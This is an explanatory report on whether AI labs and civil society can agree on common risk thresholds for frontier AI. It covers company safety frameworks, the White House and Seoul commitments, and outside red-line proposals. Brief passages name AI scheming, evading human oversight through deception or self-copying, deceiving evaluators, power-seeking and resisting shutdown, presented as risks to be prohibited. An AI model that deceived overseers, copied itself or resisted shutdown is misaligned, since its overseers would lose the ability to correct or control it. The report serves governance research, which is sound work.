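# Common risk thresholds for frontier AI: can civil society and the laboratories agree?

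## What risk thresholds are and what sharing them would mean

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most have published a safety framework, a policy on severe risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. In it, the company defines levels of danger, called thresholds, and promises to add safeguards or stop if one of its models reaches them. Each company sets its own thresholds and mostly runs its own tests.

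Two companies can therefore both keep their promises while accepting quite different levels of risk. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards under OpenAI's framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had no equivalent threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first postponed a decision on a cyber threshold and then, in February 2026, dropped the category from its policy, though it continued to test for the ability. An Anthropic model with Astra's skills would not have triggered any threshold under that version of the policy.

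Anthropic may be just as careful in practice, but an outsider can't tell that from the two documents. Anterola and colleagues also worry that if one developer adopts a weak trigger, or one that nobody can check, its rivals will come under pressure to match it.

### Who would have to agree

The developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists the safety frameworks of the Forum's members, which at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

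The other side is civil society, meaning bodies outside both companies and governments. It includes several kinds of organisation. Independent evaluators test a developer's models or check its safety practices. One of them, the research organisation METR, has also compared twelve companies' published policies component by component (METR, 2025). Watchdogs grade what the companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, works from page-by-page quotations of the companies' documents. Academic centres supply much of the theory. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and several non-profits, found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks.

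Campaigners want limits that no company may cross. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories ask for clear and verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks. Evaluators ask for something different, because they can do useful work with a modest threshold if the test is good. A campaigner may see little point in a good test if the threshold is set in the wrong place.

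Governments are the third party. They brokered the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and only governments can turn a threshold into law.

### What a threshold can measure

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by whether they measure training compute, model capability, or risk itself. All three were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

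Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Compute is easy to count, and developers can forecast it before training, but it is a weak indicator of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less compute than people once thought necessary, while some very large models have only harmless abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses compute as its example of a proxy going wrong, and says any threshold tied to audit rules should stay open to revision. Koessler and colleagues would keep compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

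A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's "Critical" is one. Another might be the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are "if-then commitments", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of the companies' frameworks. They are also the most common kind of threshold, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine of the twelve policies.

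How much harm a model does depends not only on its capability but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well everyone else has prepared. It also depends on the release condition, meaning how the developer makes the model available: internally, to vetted users, through a public interface, or as open weights that anyone can download and alter. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released that model in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers. The risk would be very different if anyone could download the same model for free.

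A risk threshold is a stated limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have had them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and below one in a million it is "broadly acceptable".

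AI has nothing comparable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. Laws in California and New York go perhaps halfway. They define a catastrophic risk by its severity (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage) but don't specify what likelihood would be too high.

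### The case for limiting risk directly

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the more principled kind, because they concern what the public cares about. Risk thresholds can also measure different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology can't tell whether it's being equally strict about both, but it can check if it states both limits in expected deaths.

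A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide, once the results are in, that the risk is acceptable. Setting a limit beforehand makes that harder. If a regulator fixes only the limit, companies can look for the cheapest and best way to stay under it, and the regulator avoids writing today's immature safeguards into law.

However, the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst cases are rare by nature. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, someone also has to decide which of its many effects to count.

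Koessler and colleagues admit a weakness in the timing argument. If the limit is fixed in advance, a company under pressure can lower its risk estimate instead, which is easy when the estimate is uncertain. They suggest that regulators verify the figures, or that companies assign each step towards the harm to a different assessor, so that none of them estimates the final number. For a biological weapon, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring materials, and so on through to release.

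Their advice is a compromise in three steps:

1. Define risk thresholds.
2. Use them to help set capability thresholds.
3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

At each point the risk estimate should inform the decision without settling it. If estimates improve, they can carry more weight.

Koessler and colleagues say regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the threshold, since the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, doesn't really dispute this. It wrote that deciding on acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse". No one can simply copy a threshold from elsewhere, because the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across other industries and countries.

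### A worked example, with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is made up. Suppose that criminals attempt 100 attacks of a certain kind each year, that 1% succeed, and that each success kills 50 people. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success:

100 × 0.01 × 50 = 50 deaths a year.

Suppose society decides to tolerate at most 10 more deaths a year because of AI. That limit is the risk threshold, and it caps expected deaths at 60 a year. If the number of attempts and the deaths per success stay the same, expected deaths reach the cap when the success rate is 60 ÷ (100 × 50), or 1.2%.

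A developer can't observe that rate in advance, but it can test its model and ask experts what success rate they would expect if attackers had a model with a given score. The score at which they expect 1.2% becomes the capability threshold. The test score is then a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for a level of risk.

The example is simple because it holds two of the three numbers fixed. A wide release could also lead more people to try. If attempts doubled to 200, the cap would be a success rate of 0.6%, which is lower than the rate before AI. Anterola and colleagues let attempts, success rates and release conditions vary in their July 2026 calculation.

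A real study has attempted the last step, converting a test score into a success rate. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about creating and deploying malware, one stage of an attack on a large company. The experts saw five hacking exercises of rising difficulty from a benchmark called Cybench. For each exercise, they estimated the attackers' chance of success if it were the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve. They made their first estimates alone, discussed them, and then revised them.

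Without AI, the assumed chance was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench exercises. They disagreed widely, and the team had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The decision in the invented case depends on a much finer distinction, between 1.0% and 1.2%. A later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), extends the procedure to every number in a risk model and gives each estimate a confidence interval, which at least makes the uncertainty explicit.

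Tests also stop being useful once models score near the maximum. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because the best models were scoring about 93% on it. When this happens, a capability threshold tied to a score on that test needs a new test and a new round of expert estimates.

The ten extra deaths in the example are a marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The size of that risk depends on what counts as already existing. Suppose three developers release models one after another, and each raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. If each developer counts from the world as its rivals left it, each has added ten deaths and stayed within the limit, but the success rate has risen to 1.6% and expected deaths to 80. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Counting from a fixed year would prevent it, but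 a careful developer might then have to hold back a model because of dangers that others had already created. The Forum left the choice open and said that common practice across the industry would help.

### Four things that developers could share

People who call for common thresholds may have any of four things in mind, and agreement on one doesn't bring the others with it.

**The list of risks** is the easiest part to share. The frameworks of all the Frontier Model Forum's members cover at least two of the same three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI system. Some companies' lists differ (METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular fields of use), but the overlap is large. Listing a risk also commits a company to little, because it hasn't yet said how much of that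 risk is too much.

**The trigger** is the level at which the company must act. In the invented example, two developers might both list "attacks of this kind" but act at different success rates, one at 1.2% (60 expected deaths) and the other at 1.5% (75 expected deaths).

**The measurement** decides whether a model has reached the trigger. Two developers could both write 1.2% into their policies and still reach different conclusions about the same model, because one uses a harder test, consults a more lenient panel of experts, or gives the model less computing time to finish the test. Companies often rely on private, internal tests, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the result, in which case identical wording is of little use.

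**The required response** is what the company does next. It might strengthen its security, restrict access, delay the release or stop training. Someone must also judge whether the safeguards are enough once they are in place, and the frameworks describe this test in general terms that each company interprets for itself. The Frontier Model Forum quotes OpenAI asking whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" it.

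### Why a floor differs from identical rules

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor rather than one rulebook for every developer. All developers would share a minimum threshold and measure it the same way, but any developer could set a stricter one. With a floor at 1.2%, a cautious company could still act at 1.1%, but no company could wait until 1.3%.

Identical rules would be harder to write and in some ways worse. A developer that publishes open weights can't monitor how people use the model or take it back, so it needs different safeguards from one that serves a few hundred vetted customers. A single rule would also tend to be set at the level the least willing company would accept, and would then hold stricter companies down to that level. A floor limits how far standards can fall, but it gives companies no reason to stay above it, so a stricter company can relax to the minimum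 and remain in good standing.

The shared measurement matters as much as the minimum, because it would let outsiders compare and audit developers against that minimum straight away. But penalties would require a body with the power to demand audits and punish failures, and in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues found none that could do so for a minimum across companies.

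## The first voluntary commitments, July 2023 to May 2024

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the commitments under safety, security and public trust.

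For safety, the companies would red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), let outsiders do the same, and share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. For security, they would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. To earn public trust, they would mark AI-generated audio and images, report on what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

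The companies accepted a general duty to make products safe before release, and they agreed to test for several of the dangers their safety frameworks now cover, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. But none of the eight commitments set a level of danger at which a company had to withhold a model.

The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on the market. In September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. That brought in companies well behind the frontier, but each company's duties then began at a different level of capability.

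Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's members describe their safety frameworks as a way to manage risks that ordinary corporate risk management may not handle well.

### Where the idea of a trigger came from

Anthropic was thinking about conditional limits before the White House commitments. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* quotes the company's announcement of 8 March 2023. Anthropic planned to promise to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

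Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the non-profit ARC Evals were developing, and thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center, became METR at the end of 2023.

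ARC Evals published its own account a week later, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each developer's policy to have five parts:

- **Limits:** which test results would mean that it's unsafe to go on making models more capable.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs.
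- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the safeguards can't catch up.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer does all this, and criticise it.

Its example was a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the weights. If it couldn't prevent the misuse, it couldn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't prevent the theft, it would have to secure the weights as best it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

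ARC Evals hoped that this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests worked, development would stop when danger appeared and continue otherwise. But ARC Evals admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Some readers also worried that ARC Evals seemed to be recommending such policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. ARC Evals revised its text in October 2023 to make clear that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and didn't intend them to replace regulation.

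A pause by only the cautious developers would also let the incautious ones take the lead. ARC Evals suggested an escape clause under which a developer that had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, might in some circumstances carry on. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe, a requirement perhaps meant to discourage use of the clause.

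Anthropic's policy has most of these parts. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at level 2, where models show early signs of dangerous abilities but can't yet do much with them. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for the first condition. It defined the second as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks, a test it developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

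At level 3, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal a model's weights. It also promised not to deploy a level 3 model until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. It left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training its first level 3 model.

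The policy also had an early answer to the "risk creep" described above. Anthropic could move a model down a level if society's defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere, but not on the grounds that rivals had released equally dangerous models, since allowing this would invite a "race to the bottom".

ARC Evals deserves much of the credit for capability-triggered policies, but probably not all of it, since Anthropic had announced a very similar plan in March. ARC Evals clearly contributed a template that any developer could use and helped design one of Anthropic's two triggers. This is the earliest case of an outside body shaping a company's thresholds. ARC Evals could only advise, and Anthropic made the final decision on where to set the thresholds.

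### Bletchley and two more frameworks

The British government took up the idea that autumn, as it prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends nine practices to developers, six of which many leading companies had already agreed to in July. The government listed a newer practice first, "responsible capability scaling", in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and are ready to pause if the safeguards aren't in place.

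According to Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), the government also wanted thresholds precise enough that any observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Anthropic's phrase "substantially increase" wouldn't meet that standard, although its 50% success rate might.

Companies published their safety policies the week before the summit. In its submission, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic repeated its promise to pause, noted that it was adopting its policy unilaterally, and said it would like every frontier developer to have one.

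At the summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The promise was unusually easy to check, because a named body was due to receive the access and knew whether it had.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. ARC Evals had hoped that more than one developer would adopt such a policy within a few months, and it was about right, at least on timing. Pistillo describes all three frameworks as based on capability thresholds.

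METR compared the three and found that each had conditions for halting and a plan for testing. The companies had developed accountability least, although it was the part of the ARC Evals template that mattered most to outsiders. They had only said they intended to explore options such as oversight by a board or third party.

Critics also found the triggers loose. Pistillo collects several complaints. Reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic was still working out its highest thresholds in October 2024. The frameworks also became outdated quickly. OpenAI's o1 model drew attention to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, but the Preparedness Framework had no category for it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term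 Benefit*, objected that Google DeepMind had listed dangerous capabilities and security levels without committing to a specific level for any capability. A forum comment is weak evidence, but if the commenter is right, DeepMind's framework was closer to a list of risks than to a trigger with a required response.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, along with xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung, China's Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

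The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a new promise that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. The companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained the change and their reasons. The text then repeats the White House promises almost item by item, and eight clauses follow.

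Under **Clause I**, companies assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the model's abilities, the safeguards and the setting, as well as the results of outside evaluations where appropriate.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests what taking this clause seriously would involve. Before training, a company could disclose how much computing power it plans to use, how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model might approach a threshold. Outsiders could check these figures against one another, because computing power and data roughly indicate how capable a model will be. After training, they could compare the forecast with the result. Belfield accepts that such disclosures could reveal costs and release dates to rivals, so some details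 might have to go only to governments.

Under Clause II, each company must set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must check whether a model has crossed them and monitor how close the model is to crossing them. It must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined.

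The clause leaves open who does the deeming. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but each company picks the actors and decides how much their input counts. Each company can also choose what to measure, because the definitions at the end allow thresholds based on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting of deployment or other factors, as long as it's possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. One company could set a limit on expected deaths and another a limit on hacking skill, and both would comply, though it would be hard to tell which limit was stricter.

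Clauses III and IV require companies to describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, including through security for unreleased weights. If a model reaches a threshold, they may develop or deploy it further only if they assess that the remaining risk would be below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can reduce the risk enough. This is a real promise to stop, made jointly by companies from several countries, but the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

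Clauses V and VI are mostly administrative. They commit companies to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, to contribute to international standards, and to assign staff and resources to the work.

Clause VII requires public transparency about all of this, with two exceptions. A company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Here too, the company decides whether an exception applies. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government.

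Only Clause VIII mentions civil society by name. Companies must explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks, so a company that involved none of these groups could comply by saying so.

The signatories therefore shared a procedure, but each chose its own threshold and how to measure it. Several outsiders still welcomed the agreement in the UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which naturally favoured supporters. METR's Beth Barnes called for international agreement on "red lines" and was glad to see companies setting some. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio added that regulation would have to follow. Yi Zeng, of the Center for Long-term AI in China, came closest to asking for common thresholds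 when he said he wanted the companies' thresholds to be "interoperable", so that they protected everyone.

### What the governments undertook

The day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds".

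The statement's wording is more tentative. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian Government, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and have "the ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit. The statement gives two examples of such risks, neither of which covers cyberattacks: a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

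Civil society had a larger role in this plan than in the companies' commitments, because ministers named it as a partner in finding the thresholds. The two documents also covered different levels of risk. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, explained that companies would set the level beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while governments would set the level at which risks become severe. In principle, the governments' work could have given every company the same starting point.

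China joined the ministers' discussions at the summit but did not sign their statement. The Chinese developer Zhipu had signed the companies' commitments the day before. According to Pistillo, 17 Chinese developers later made their own safety commitments, which included defining "realistic safety risk baselines".

Almost a year after the Paris summit, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* still found no universally accepted set of risk thresholds.

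### Whether the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues tested the White House commitments by turning them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments and applied it to all sixteen signatories, a slightly different group from the sixteen at Seoul. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

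The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, none got full marks, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives 22.9%, but the average can't exceed 21% with that many zeros and no full marks. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

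A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish anything. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so others could probably disclose more than they did.

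High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions undermined the same goal. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

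The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the early signers may already have followed the practices in the commitments, the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. To separate the effect of the commitments from existing practice, they suggest that companies report six months after signing on what they have done for each commitment and what they would have done anyway. They also want future commitments to state the goal and what evidence would count as meeting it.

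The Seoul commitments did better in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR found twelve companies' frameworks to compare, but this doesn't mean that twelve of the sixteen signatories complied. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* includes cyber provisions from twelve companies, two of which, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen. It includes none from six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The paper isn't presented as a complete list, so a company's absence is only weak evidence that it published nothing, and a framework that existed by January 2026 may have missed the February 2025 deadline.

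A company can also publish a framework without fulfilling clause II. Cohere, Naver and xAI all signed at Seoul and published frameworks that discuss cyber risk, but they had set no threshold for it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the quality of twelve post-Seoul frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%, while a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The low scores may partly reflect demanding criteria, since even the best practices combined earn only about half marks, but the threefold difference comes from practices that at least one company already follows. The assessment also found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them.

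## Proposals from outside the companies, 2024 to 2025

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which risks were "intolerable". Scientists, academics, think tanks and campaigners suggested limits that would apply to every developer.

### What outsiders wanted to rule out

The earliest list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, a group including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement sets five red lines, limits that no AI system may cross under any circumstances. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems wouldn't cross them.

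IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, added an early-warning threshold below the red lines. A model below this threshold would need only limited testing. For a more capable model, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The scientists meant this to build on the companies' own policies and make that "patchwork" consistent.

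Bengüsu Özcan's *AI risk thresholds*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged the governments going to Paris to adopt interim thresholds and improve them over time. The thresholds would cover three abilities and training compute. Özcan proposed no compute figure but pointed to those in EU and US rules. Governments would also agree on common definitions, and each would commit to creating a regulator by the end of 2025 to apply the international standards.

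Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed list in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and mass unemployment.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it. The signatories urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, and their number has grown to more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations. The organisers give examples of red lines but don't endorse any, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats.

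| Risk | IDAIS (Beijing) | CFG | Raman and colleagues | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantially helps people design them, or violates the weapons conventions | Can help with biological synthesis | Is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals | Helps people develop them, or violates the weapons conventions |
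| Cyberattacks | Can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss | None | Can assist novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or exposes new targets | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Copying or improving itself | Can do so without human approval and help | Can copy itself, or alter and improve its own code | Can copy itself, or do open-ended work that contributes to better models | Can do so without human authorisation |
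| Deception and loss of control | Misleads its designers or regulators about the other lines; unduly increases its own power | None | Substantially and persistently deceives its evaluators | Humans can't shut it down at once after losing control |
| Persuasion | None | None | Misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm; more effective identity fraud | Better-than-expert persuasion that manipulates large populations |
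| Military use | None | None | Can help to develop offensive autonomous weapons | Killing without meaningful human control; AI control of nuclear launches |
| Other harms to people and society | None | None | Illegal toxic content; substantial discrimination; job losses that leave large groups destitute | Child sexual abuse material; mass surveillance; posing as a human |

All four lists cover weapons of mass destruction and self-copying, and three cover cyberattacks. The companies' frameworks concentrate on the same areas, and part of this overlap comes from borrowing. Raman and colleagues took some of their autonomy thresholds from OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, and Özcan also drew on company frameworks.

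The proposals also have people in common. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped found the Dialogues, co-chaired the expert group behind the OECD's work on thresholds, attended a workshop for the Berkeley paper and signed the Global Call. The overlap between the lists is therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it first appears. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops, but they convened those workshops themselves.

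### Turning a red line into a threshold

A red line can be much stricter than a company's threshold for the same danger. The Beijing scientists would prohibit any system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. OpenAI's Astra can find and exploit software flaws by itself, so it arguably crosses that line. If so, the red line would have prohibited building Astra, while OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards.

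Whether Astra has crossed the line depends on what counts as "serious". The Beijing statement also uses "unduly" and "substantially", which are as loose as the wording critics found in the companies' frameworks. Supporters of the Global Call discuss this problem in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's website, using the red line against seeking power as their example. It's unclear whether giving a persuasive answer, or looking for more computing power to finish a harmless task, should count as seeking power.

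One proposal is to describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that definitely isn't, then use specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. For power-seeking, it would ban actions that leave a system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is more precise, but "substantially" is still vague. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves actions that a tester can identify.

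Raman and colleagues partly define a "substantial" increase in risk as one that is more than detectable. A good study can detect a very small effect, and if every such effect counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Raman and colleagues would set most thresholds at the substantial level, to leave a margin before the risk becomes severe. For models with open weights, they suggest a limit about halfway to the skill of a human expert.

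Raman and colleagues also consider how to treat uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is a 1.2% success rate for attackers, and a study estimates the rate for a new model at 1.1%, with a confidence interval from 0.9% to 1.4%. The model passes if the developer compares only the central estimate with the threshold, but fails if the whole interval must lie below 1.2%. They accept either method, but want the developer to run a larger study if the interval includes the threshold.

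However, the paper leaves the hardest numbers blank. Its sample threshold for misinformation refers to a reach of "x%" and engagement above "y%". Raman and colleagues present their work as a template and say they don't explicitly draw red lines.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, ran its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* until 1 October 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), a team from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They also reported a survey that asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. The OECD proposed no thresholds of its own. When Schuett and colleagues published the results, they still thought it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how anyone should set them.

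### Who should decide what is safe enough

At the Paris summit, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held a session on thresholds. Participants included the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office, the non-profits SaferAI and Humane Intelligence, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the organisers' summary, the participants acknowledged that setting a threshold means deciding "how safe is safe enough?" and therefore involves value judgements. Stating the threshold as a precise probability can hide those judgements by making it look like a technical finding.

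Raman and colleagues give examples of the judgements that setting a threshold requires. A society that measures harm by quality of life may tolerate different risks from one that counts deaths. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. No test of a model can settle such questions, so they conclude that companies shouldn't set the limits alone. For risks that build up across society, they propose that researchers and civil society assess how severe the harm is, regulators decide how much is acceptable, and developers keep their models within that level.

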